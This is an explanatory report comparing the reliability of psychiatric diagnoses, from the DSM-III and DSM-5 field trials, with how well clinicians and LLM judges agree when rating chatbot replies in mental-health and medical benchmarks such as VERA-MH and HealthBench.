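In 1974 Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss used kappa, then a fairly new statistic, to recalculate the results of six earlier studies. The values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across 18 diagnostic categories, with a mean of 0.52. Kappa was 0.57 for schizophrenia and 0.41 for affective (mood) disorders. They called reliability "only satisfactory" for three categories, "no better than fair" for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest.

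Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, object that the results did not require those words. The grades overlapped so much that a kappa of 0.60 could have fallen into any of them. Spitzer and Fleiss could as easily have reported that psychiatrists agreed more often than chance would predict in every category of every study. They also had a reason to choose gloomy words, because Spitzer was developing a remedy and was about to lead the revision of the American diagnostic manual.

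### The DSM-III trials and their critics

That manual is the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. Its second edition described many disorders only vaguely. The third, DSM-III, published in 1980, listed specific criteria for each diagnosis, much as a detailed rubric lists criteria for judging harm.

To test the criteria, Spitzer's group asked clinicians around the country to pair up with a colleague and diagnose several patients independently. *DSM-III field trials*, a 1979 report by Spitzer, Forman and Nee, covers the first 281 adults. For the main psychiatric disorders, kappa was 0.78 when both clinicians took part in the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. For a second class of disorders, mostly personality disorders, it was 0.61 and 0.54.

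The figure that people usually quote is an overall kappa of 0.72, from the manual itself. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, set the manual's kappas beside those from two earlier publications, the 1974 reanalysis and a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues in which clinicians used explicit criteria and interviewed patients separately:

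| | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III trials, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Affective disorders, combined | 0.41 | – | 0.83 |
| Mania | – | 0.82 | – |
| Depression | – | 0.55 | – |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The DSM-III column seems to show that written criteria greatly improved reliability, and many people read it that way. The psychiatrist Gerald Klerman wrote that "in principle, the reliability problem has been solved." When work began on a revised edition, its developers announced no plans to test reliability again.

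Kirk and Kutchins make two objections that are hard to answer. First, kappas for individual categories varied enormously, in some cases from 0 to 1, so an overall figure hid large differences between categories. Second, no study compared DSM-III directly with an earlier edition. The 1974 and 1980 figures came from different patients, clinicians and study designs. Volunteers who choose a colleague as their partner may also think more alike than two strangers would.

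*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes further weaknesses in the DSM-III field trials. About a third of the patients had a single interview that both clinicians rated, which makes agreement easier. Many individual diagnoses had fewer than six patients, so Spitzer's group merged them into broad classes and gave no confidence intervals. Merging can raise agreement, because two clinicians who disagree about which anxiety disorder a patient has can still agree that it is an anxiety disorder.

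Written criteria probably helped. Even the kappa of 0.66 from separate interviews is well above the 1974 average, and the 1977 study found high agreement on mania and anxiety. But agreement on schizophrenia barely changed in that study, and nobody knows how much the criteria contributed to the later rise in agreement. The developers of a safety rubric can easily avoid this uncertainty by randomly assigning raters to the old or the new wording and having both groups judge the same responses.

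Reliability was a secondary concern in the development of DSM-IV, published in 1994. Its developers mostly used carefully selected patients, structured research interviews and highly trained clinicians. When they did check agreement, they often had two clinicians watch the same videotape.

### Two interviews for every patient

The organizers of the DSM-5 trials wanted to test diagnoses as they are made in ordinary clinics. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes how 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients at eleven academic centers, ten in the United States and one in Toronto. The clinicians ranged from senior psychiatrists to social workers and had about four hours of formal training in the new criteria and the study's procedures.

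Each patient had appointments with two randomly chosen clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. The organizers judged this gap long enough for the second diagnosis to be independent and short enough that few patients would recover or develop a new disorder. Neither clinician knew the other's diagnosis or the one the patient had arrived with. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way and then completed a computerized checklist of symptoms. More than 86% of the patients returned for the second interview.

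Rare disorders, like rare harms, are hard to study with a simple random sample. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder and a precise kappa needs about 28 of them, the sample would have to include 560 people. Clarke and colleagues sorted patients by their existing diagnosis or symptoms, oversampled the rare groups, and weighted the results to match the clinic's real mix. Testers could do the same with chatbot conversations by using an inexpensive classifier to find likely harmful ones. Even with oversampling, 21 of the study's 60 planned tests, each of one diagnosis at one center, had too few patients or gave too imprecise a result.

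Regier and colleagues obtained usable kappas for 23 diagnoses, and none reached 0.80. Five were between 0.60 and 0.79, nine between 0.40 and 0.59, six between 0.20 and 0.39, and three below 0.20. The table shows a selection of the adult diagnoses. Each patient number is a count of everyone who had two interviews at the centers that tested that diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Kappa (95% interval) | Kappa at each center |
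|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 393 | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 496 | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 335 | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 493 | 0.54 (0.43 to 0.66) | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 380 | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 264 | 0.40 (0.27 to 0.54) | 0.40 |
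| Major depressive disorder | 856 | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 197 | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 406 | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) | −0.04, 0.19 |

Among children, kappa was 0.69 for autism spectrum disorder and 0.61 for ADHD, but again only 0.28 for depression.

Kappa, as calculated in these trials, is the chance that the second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first did, minus the chance that the second makes it when the first did not. In Houston, clinicians diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. Patients diagnosed with depression by the first clinician therefore had only about a 52% chance of receiving the same diagnosis from the second, compared with about 27% for the other patients. For PTSD at the same center, the chances were about 82% and 13%.

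Even the journal that published the trials misjudged how raw agreement relates to kappa. Its editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, illustrates a kappa of 0.46 with an illness that appears in 10% of patients and on which two colleagues agree 85% of the time. If both colleagues diagnose the illness in 10% of patients, 85% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.17. A kappa of 0.46 would require about 90% agreement.

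The low figure for depression was embarrassing because depression is so common, but it was also the trials' most informative result. The criteria for depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording cannot have caused the disagreement. The researchers also scored generalized anxiety under both the old and the proposed criteria, and kappa was much the same. Regier and colleagues concluded that the results for these two disorders show how much the change in trial design matters.

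They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to patients with several disorders at once. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems in the same patient, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. Kappa will then be high for PTSD and low for the other three, although both clinicians noticed much the same symptoms. Safety raters who sort one response into several overlapping harm categories face the same difficulty.

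Agreement on the same diagnosis sometimes differed greatly between centers. Kappa for mild neurocognitive disorder was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA, although both used the same criteria. The centers treated different kinds of patients and employed different mixes of clinicians, and the trials can't show how much each contributed to the gap. A kappa therefore measures how consistently particular people applied a set of criteria to particular cases. A team that borrows another team's rubric shouldn't assume it will reach the published level of agreement.

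### The dispute over what is acceptable

In January 2012, a year before the trial's results came out, its statistician Helena Kraemer and four colleagues published a commentary on what to expect, *DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?* They called a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable, and said anything above 0.8 would be almost miraculous.

They based their argument on comparisons with the rest of medicine, where they put the usual reliability of diagnoses at 0.4 to 0.6, according to Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012). When two doctors separately checked for anemia by looking at the lining of a patient's eyelids, kappa was 0.36 in one case and 0.60 in another. For findings from pelvic examinations, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. Kraemer also expected rare diagnoses to be less reliable, because a little noise easily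 obscures a weak signal.

Spitzer, Williams and Endicott replied that accepting such values would be a step backward. They pointed out that separate interviews in the DSM-III trials had produced a kappa of 0.66, so ordinary clinicians could do better. They also objected to treating a few poor results from medicine as a standard. One of Kraemer's examples, a study of children's skin infections, had kappas of 0.39 to 0.43, which its own authors had called poor. In Psychiatric Times' *Two Fallacies Invalidate DSM-5 Field Trials*, a critic called the commentary an attempt "to soften us up" for bad news.

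Announcing a standard before seeing the results is good practice, so the timing gives little reason for suspicion. The choice of standard is more open to criticism. Kraemer and colleagues had good reason to expect a lower kappa from a harder test, but that doesn't make the diagnosis any more dependable for the patient, who may still receive a different one next week. Spitzer's side had a weakness too, because the 0.66 came from volunteers sorting patients into broad classes. It is poor evidence that clinicians could reach the same figure for a specific diagnosis such as major depression.

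Researchers also changed the adjectives they used for a given level of reliability. Spitzer and Fleiss had called agreement of 0.57 on schizophrenia "no better than fair", while the DSM-5 researchers called 0.46 "good". The range from 0.2 to 0.4, which the commentary had called acceptable, became "questionable" in the final reports. Clarke and colleagues also set a stricter scale for symptom scores than for diagnoses, although both measures have a maximum of 1. A reliability of 0.35 was "questionable" for a diagnosis and "unacceptable" for a score. Readers of research on harm labels can also avoid being misled by ignoring the adjective and looking at the number and the study design.

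### Why sharing an interview raises agreement

Two clinicians who see the man with the racing heart can disagree for three reasons. They may have different information, because one asks how often he checks his pulse and the other never raises it. They may both hear him mention checking it, but only one notices that he does it twenty times a day. Or they may both notice this but apply different criteria, so that one considers it enough to diagnose health anxiety and the other does not.

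When both clinicians sit in on one interview or watch one recording, only their own inconsistency lowers kappa, Kraemer explained in Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability*. When they interview the patient separately, the patient's inconsistency lowers it too, since the same person may present differently on another day. Earlier trials also tended to inflate agreement by using expert raters and by comparing people who were plainly ill with people who were plainly well.

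The DSM-III trials give a rough measure of the effect, 0.78 against 0.66, though the two figures may come from different kinds of patients. *Method matters* (Chmielewski and colleagues, 2015) made a closer comparison, using DSM-IV criteria and a structured interview. The average kappa was 0.80 across 49 patients when a second clinician rated an audio recording of the first interview, but 0.47 across 218 patients when a second clinician conducted a new interview. The patients' own reports of their symptoms stayed stable between interviews, and changes in those reports were not associated with changes in diagnosis. Real changes in the patients are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop.

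Other evidence supports this. In tests of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's newest classification, two clinicians attended the same interview. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria for the mood disorders* (Parker, 2025) reports that the lowest kappa for any disorder was 0.45. In the DSM-5 trials, nine of the 23 diagnoses fell below 0.40. The two projects tested different criteria, so study design doesn't explain the whole gap.

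Changing the kind of interview also lowers agreement. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia*, pooled 15 kappas from 13 studies that compared a standardized interview or questionnaire with a clinician's ordinary assessment, and found an average of 0.41. They suspect the two methods bring out different information, but results varied widely between studies, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for most of the variation.

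Rating a fixed AI transcript resembles the easier design, because every rater reads the same words and nobody can ask the user a follow-up question. If raters still disagree about harm, they must have noticed different things, applied different criteria or filled in missing facts differently.

High agreement on a transcript can also be misleading, because every rater lacks the information that the first interviewer failed to ask for. If she never asks about hallucinations, neither rater can count them, and both will probably agree that the patient isn't psychotic. Similarly, if the chatbot never asks the man how often he seeks reassurance, raters may all pass its reply because none of them knows the answer.

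The nearest equivalent of a separate interview would be to run the conversation again and give the chatbot's new reply to a different rater. Agreement would then be lower, because the chatbot's answers vary too. That lower figure is arguably more relevant for a benchmark presented as a measure of how a chatbot behaves, rather than of how harmful one saved reply is.

### The same written cases for 1,038 doctors

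In the newest large study, doctors who judged the same case all had the same information. In 2025, Boberg and colleagues recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America. Each doctor was asked to read two of nine written cases, chosen at random, and pick a diagnosis for each from a list of 30. The doctors returned 1,902 diagnoses. The researchers then merged related diagnoses, so that two subtypes of schizophrenia, for instance, counted as a match.

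Two doctors reading the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for both residents and other doctors, but these differences were not statistically significant. Agreement also did not differ significantly with years of experience, which ranged from under five to more than fifteen.

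This is far below the 0.80 that Chmielewski and colleagues found with recordings, although in both studies the doctors judging a case all had the same information. The choice of cases explains some of the gap. Four of the nine cases depicted schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder, partly because earlier research had found schizophrenia hard to diagnose. Based on the published shares of each diagnosis, two doctors would agree on these four cases about a third of the time, and on the other five about 72% of the time. Nine different cases could therefore have produced a very different alpha, even though the confidence interval is narrow (0.46 to 0.51).

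Boberg and colleagues suggest that 0.48 may be close to an upper bound for routine practice, because real interviews add more sources of disagreement. The short list of options and the merged categories support this view, since both make agreement easier. But the researchers did not instruct the doctors to work through the diagnostic criteria, and a doctor puzzled by a real patient can ask another question. The upper bound is plausible for patients as difficult as these, but less so for patients in an average clinic.

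Experts had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each case, and 66% of the doctors' answers matched it, but the rate varied widely. It was 94% for bipolar disorder, 92% for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 88% for depression. But in one schizophrenia case, 41% of the doctors chose OCD and only 37% chose schizophrenia. In another, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% chose schizophrenia.

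If the experts were right, a majority vote would therefore have produced the wrong label for both patients. Adding more doctors would not have helped, because the mistakes were not random. Many doctors seem to have focused on the most noticeable symptom, such as obsessive thoughts, and given too little weight to signs of psychosis. Under ICD-10, the international classification they were using, schizophrenia takes precedence in this situation, but the doctors did not apply that rule consistently.

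Safety rubrics also contain rules, such as AILuminate's rule on disclaimers, that let one feature of a response override the general impression. The experience with ICD-10 suggests that writing such a rule down isn't enough to ensure that even professionals follow it. Testers would have to include cases where the rule conflicts with the first impression and check whether raters follow the rule.

### How far the comparison with harm judgments goes

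Training can raise agreement on a fixed text. Before Rocha Neto and colleagues selected and graded studies for their review, two of them practiced on blocks of ten papers and agreed not to start until their kappa reached 0.8. It was 0.81 after the third block. A team labeling chatbot responses could do the same, but two people who train together also learn each other's mistakes.

Even well-trained raters can agree on a label that lacks validity, as with the disclaimer rule. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which clinicians can detect reliably even though patients with fever do not all have the same disease.

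However, psychiatrists can test a diagnosis in ways that are mostly unavailable to raters of a single response. In the tradition Surís and colleagues describe, researchers check whether patients with the same diagnosis have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatments and have relatives with the same disorder. A clinician can also see a patient again and change the diagnosis as the illness develops, while a rater who marks a chatbot's reply as harmful almost never learns what the user did next.

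These numbers are hard to compare with those for harm labels, because choosing a diagnosis from a list of 30 and giving a yes/no harm label have different levels of chance agreement, and the cases differ in difficulty. It would be especially misleading to defend a kappa of 0.3 for harm labels by noting that psychiatrists reached only 0.28 for depression, since those psychiatrists each interviewed the patient separately, whereas harm raters all read the same transcript. The closer comparisons are the 0.78 and 0.80 from shared interviews and, for difficult written cases, the 0.48 from Boberg and colleagues.

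## How far clinicians agree about AI responses

In two studies from 2026, mental health clinicians judged written exchanges with chatbots, and agreement was much higher in one study than in the other. Three psychiatrists who rated single replies had reliabilities of 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.48 that doctors reached on difficult written cases. Six clinicians who rated whole conversations about suicide reached 0.77, about the level two psychiatrists reach when they share an interview. Both groups had practiced with a written rubric beforehand.

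### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, wrote 90 prompts covering ten kinds of risk, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and punishing ADHD behavior. The prompts varied in how ill the user seemed and how openly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every prompt. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and discussing practice ratings, then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written each reply.

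The table shows six of the eight factors. The last three columns are each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
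| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

About 19% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's severity scores reflects real differences between replies. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raises the figure to 41%, which is still low for a score that might decide whether a company releases a chatbot.

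Jafari and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a higher harm score means more harm or less. In their rubric, a severity score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. A higher likelihood score also means that harm is less likely. But in their results, they write that higher harm scores mean more harm, and they conclude that rater C found the replies the most dangerous.

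The rubric is almost certainly right about the direction of the harm scale. The psychiatrists had it on screen while they scored, and the paper counts a high harm score as a good mark in its overall averages, such as 3.64 for rater C. If the scale ran the other way, all three psychiatrists would have considered the typical reply close to lethal. So rater C saw the least harm in the replies, while giving them the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. The scale's direction doesn't affect the reliability figures, but the paper is wrong to describe rater C as severe on every count.

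The negative alpha for boundaries mostly reflects a difference in how leniently the psychiatrists scored, which can make alpha negative on its own. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies: 96% of those that A scored 4 and, by the published counts, 89% of the rest. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others tended to score it low, but C's scores varied too little to follow that pattern.

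Jafari and colleagues also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the highest-stakes replies, those about suicidal thoughts. Scores for these replies lay on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three raters, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD (95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.26). The pattern may well be real, but this is weak evidence for it. The difference is small, is based on 36 replies of each kind, and covers all eight factors, not just harm. Scores can also differ more when the replies themselves vary more in quality, and this measure doesn't correct for that.

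### The three outlooks

After scoring the replies, each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might lead a person to close the chat and not try again. Rater C emphasized culture and context, arguing that a reply suited to one community may be completely wrong for another.

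The clinicians disagreed most about what a chatbot should disclose about itself. Clinician C gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Clinician A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy. Both views are defensible, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the low reliability reflects differing clinical philosophies rather than measurement error.

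The interviews make that believable for boundaries but are weaker evidence for the other factors. Only one person represents each outlook, and the researchers held the interviews partly to explain patterns they had already found in the scores. The outlooks also don't predict the harm scores very well when the harm scale is read in the correct direction. The "safety-first" rater A scores in the middle, and rater B, who worried about coldness, is the harshest.

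Some of the scores may not be separate judgments. Across the raters, severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, although a reply can easily be warm and still overstep. B may have scored both factors from one overall impression. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so part of the disagreement could also come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently over time.

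### Six clinicians and 90 conversations

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. The mental health company Spring Health built the benchmark and employed all six raters. In a manuscript of the same study, *VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the researchers declare that they all work for the company and hold equity in it. They have published the conversations, ratings and code, so outsiders can check the results.

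Language models played users based on ten profiles, ranging from no suicide risk to immediate risk, and talked with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 for up to 20 turns. One psychologist and two counselors or family therapists rated each of the 90 conversations. They filled in a 30-item form, with items such as whether the chatbot had given a 24-hour crisis line. Their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions, from "best practice" through "suboptimal" (flaws unlikely to hurt anyone directly) to "high potential for harm". The most serious failing decided the rating. If the user showed no sign of suicide risk, the clinicians could mark a dimension as not relevant.

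The three clinicians' ratings had an alpha of 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three gave the same rating in 75% of cases. Based on the published counts, when one clinician chose "high potential for harm", a second did so between 74% and 90% of the time.

When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 63 of 229 disagreements. This is partly due to the form's design. If one clinician overlooks the sentence in which the chatbot gave a crisis line, that single different answer can move the rating from the best category to the worst. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the rubric's validity.

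### How the LLM judges compared

GPT-4o rated the same conversations on the same form. Its alpha with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, and three other LLM judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These figures don't show that an LLM judge is more reliable than a clinician, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one person's. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

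The judges were less good at finding the worst behavior. They caught 77% to 85% of the 106 majority ratings of "high potential for harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four but the lowest sensitivity, so a developer who chose a judge by alpha alone would have picked the one that missed the most high-harm ratings. GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity, with an alpha of only 0.78.

The overall figures also hide a large difference on one dimension. The table gives the share of ratings that were "high potential for harm", added up across the reasons Bentley and colleagues list.

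| Dimension | Clinicians | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms risk | 54% | 50% |
| Guides to human care | 50% | 56% |
| Follows AI boundaries | 14% | 3% |
| Detects potential risk | 1% | 0% |
| Supportive conversation | 1% | 0% |

When clinicians faulted a response on boundaries, their usual reason was that the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition. They gave this reason in 10% of their ratings, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o either missed diagnoses or applied a narrower definition of them. It could therefore rate a chatbot that diagnoses its users as much safer than the clinicians would.

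In Bentley and colleagues' full counts, the GPT-4o judge underestimated serious harm 61 times and overestimated it 53 times compared with individual clinicians, which shows no tendency to err on the side of caution. They suggest that it does err that way because its most common disagreement with a clinician was to choose "high potential for harm" when the clinician chose "best practice".

The judges' agreement with the majority verdict also depended on which chatbot they were rating. As a judge, GPT-4o reached an alpha of 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. It might be biased toward its own style, or its conversations may have been easier to rate, since the clinicians also agreed best with one another on them. Each of the four judges was very consistent over five runs, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, but agreement among the four was lower, at 0.78.

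Spring Health has since changed the benchmark. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 100 user profiles, in which the judge answers up to 35 questions one at a time. The published agreement figures come from the earlier version, so a new validation is needed to show whether they still hold.

### Why the two results differ

Combining dimensions can inflate agreement, but this explains little of the gap between the two studies. Bentley's alpha of 0.77 covers all five dimensions at once, while Jafari and colleagues' combined alpha was only 0.147. Among Bentley's clinicians, the dimension most in need of clearer definitions was guiding users to human care, with 34% disagreement. If that is the share of conversations without a unanimous rating, alpha for this dimension was roughly 0.6 to 0.7, which is still far above any alpha in the other study.

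How much the responses vary probably matters more. Bentley's ratings were divided fairly evenly, with 31% "best practice", 34% "suboptimal" and 24% "high potential for harm". Jafari's psychiatrists gave average harm scores between 3.94 and 4.78 out of 5, so most replies were close to the safe end, with little real difference between them for the raters to agree on. This narrow range could explain much of the low reliability on harm, but not why two psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries differed by 1.69 points on the same 360 replies.

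Longer exchanges may help raters because they reveal more about the user. Jafari's rater B remarked that each psychiatrist had to imagine the person receiving a reply, and that they might imagine different people. But raters can also overlook more in a long conversation. In practice sessions, Bentley's clinicians agreed less about chatbots that gave longer, more complicated answers. Neither study compared short and long versions of the same exchange, so the net effect of length is unknown.

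Bentley's clinicians also had more in common. They all worked for one company, and Bentley and colleagues concede that its shared culture and rules on managing risk may have inflated their agreement. One of the six had helped to write the user profiles. After every 30 conversations, the researchers checked agreement and gave the raters general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, before any feedback, and 0.77 after all 90, so the feedback didn't raise agreement, though it may have kept agreement from falling further. Because agreement was high from the start, the remaining possible explanations are the initial training, the shared employer and the form.

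The form probably contributed a lot to the disagreement. In 144 of the 322 cases where a clinician chose "high potential for harm", the reason was that the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Anyone can check a transcript for that. Similarly, the three raters who split over the reply to the man with the racing heart would probably all agree that it named the warning signs and never asked how often he had sought reassurance. Belli and colleagues report that breaking the rubric into such items made both clinicians and LLM judges more consistent, but they give no before-and-after figures.

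The topic of a reply cannot be the main obstacle to agreement. Replies about suicide were among the most disputed in Jafari's study, but the clinicians in Bentley's study agreed well, and almost all the replies they rated were about suicide.

However, itemizing also changes what raters agree about. Under the VERA-MH rubric, failing to ask about suicidal thoughts has a high potential for harm, so the raters only had to notice whether the chatbot asked. Their alpha of 0.77 shows that clinicians can apply this definition consistently, but it isn't evidence that they would have arrived at it themselves. Jafari's psychiatrists had to decide how bad each reply was, which is a harder question and closer to what most people mean by a harm judgment.

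### Physicians and yes/no criteria

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, helps to show how often physicians agree on yes/no questions when they aren't a small team of colleagues. Physicians judged whether chatbot responses met specific criteria, for example on when to refer someone to emergency care. OpenAI found that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often.

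Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two raters, and the raters disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.36. That is better than Jafari's results but far below Bentley's, so a yes/no format does not by itself produce high agreement. Many of the HealthBench criteria also require a value judgment, whereas much of Bentley's form has raters record whether the chatbot did a particular thing.

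In the same data, little of the variation in labels came from some physicians being stricter than others across the board. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute just 2.4% of it to the individual physician, and when they removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A physician's outlook might instead make them strict on certain criteria, as rater C was on disclaimers. Allowing for this accounted for roughly another 8% of the variation.

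Borgohain and Mariathas overstate disagreement over particular cases by attributing the remaining 81.8% of the variation to it. Their model has no separate term for the response being judged, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad responses. Estimated from the 22.5% of cases with a split, disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation. Consistent differences between physicians would still explain only a small part of the disagreement, at least in general medicine.

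Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group process had sorted some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such problem. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, hardly more than usual. Physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question, but they have more trouble agreeing when they must guess at the facts. This fits rater B's remark about imagining different patients, and it suggests that testers could reduce some disagreement by writing fuller prompts. The reduction would probably be small, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

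Physicians disagreed more about borderline responses than about clearly good or bad ones. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians who passed a response. The pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers calculated quality without the rating being analyzed.

### Broad ratings in other studies

Agreement also tends to be low outside psychiatry when clinicians give general impressions on a scale. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated 288 answers to questions about patients' glucose readings, half written by a chatbot and half by clinicians. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.27, very close to Jafari's combined figure. It was only 0.15 among the chatbot's answers and 0.05 among the clinicians'.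 The raters could tell the two groups apart to some extent but agreed little on which answers within a group were better. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a somewhat higher ICC of 0.43 between clinicians for MedHELM, another medical benchmark, where a panel of LLM judges reached 0.47.

In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026), ten psychiatrists rated the safety of 76 answers about the antidepressant escitalopram from ChatGPT and a specialized model. They called the answers safe about 84% of the time for both models, but their agreement, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.110. This statistic runs from 0 to 1, and ten raters whose rankings were unrelated would average about 0.1.

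That result is a little puzzling, because Hish and colleagues also report it as highly significant, and a value so close to 0.1 shouldn't be highly significant with so few answers. They may have calculated it in an unusual way. If the figure is right, the psychiatrists agreed that most answers were fine but hardly agreed on which ones weren't. The 84% would then be little help in finding and fixing the unsafe answers.

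OpenAI obtained somewhat better-looking figures by asking for a simple verdict. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations was desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the reliability depends on how common undesirable responses were. Kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if they made up half the set, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they made up a fifth. OpenAI used these ratings to report that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o. A difference that large can be detected despite a lot of random disagreement, but it could be misleading if all the experts share a bias.

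Clinicians' agreement with an LLM judge is hard to interpret without knowing how well clinicians agree with each other. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between a judge's scores and 488 ratings by 27 clinicians of how concerning a chatbot's behavior was. The judge's scores therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the clinicians' ratings, though the paper describes the judge's reliability and validity as excellent. A correlation of 0.49 is about as high as can be expected if two clinicians' ratings would also correlate at 0.5, but it is well short of what is possible if they would correlate at 0.8.

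### Can calibration cure the disagreement?

Jafari and colleagues held a 90-minute calibration session for their psychiatrists and doubt that more calibration would have helped them agree. They argue that the remaining differences come from clinical philosophy, so one psychiatrist would have to give up a considered position for the scores to match. Rater B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response," and they also argue that discussion can reveal a correct answer only if one exists.

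But the boundaries scale, where philosophy seems to matter most, also has a gap in its wording. A reply gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. It gets a 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. Many ordinary chatbot replies fit neither description because they don't mention being an AI, don't overstep, and suggest seeing a doctor. Apparently, rater C required the disclaimer and rater A did not. The raters could have agreed on a rule for such replies by discussing one in a session.

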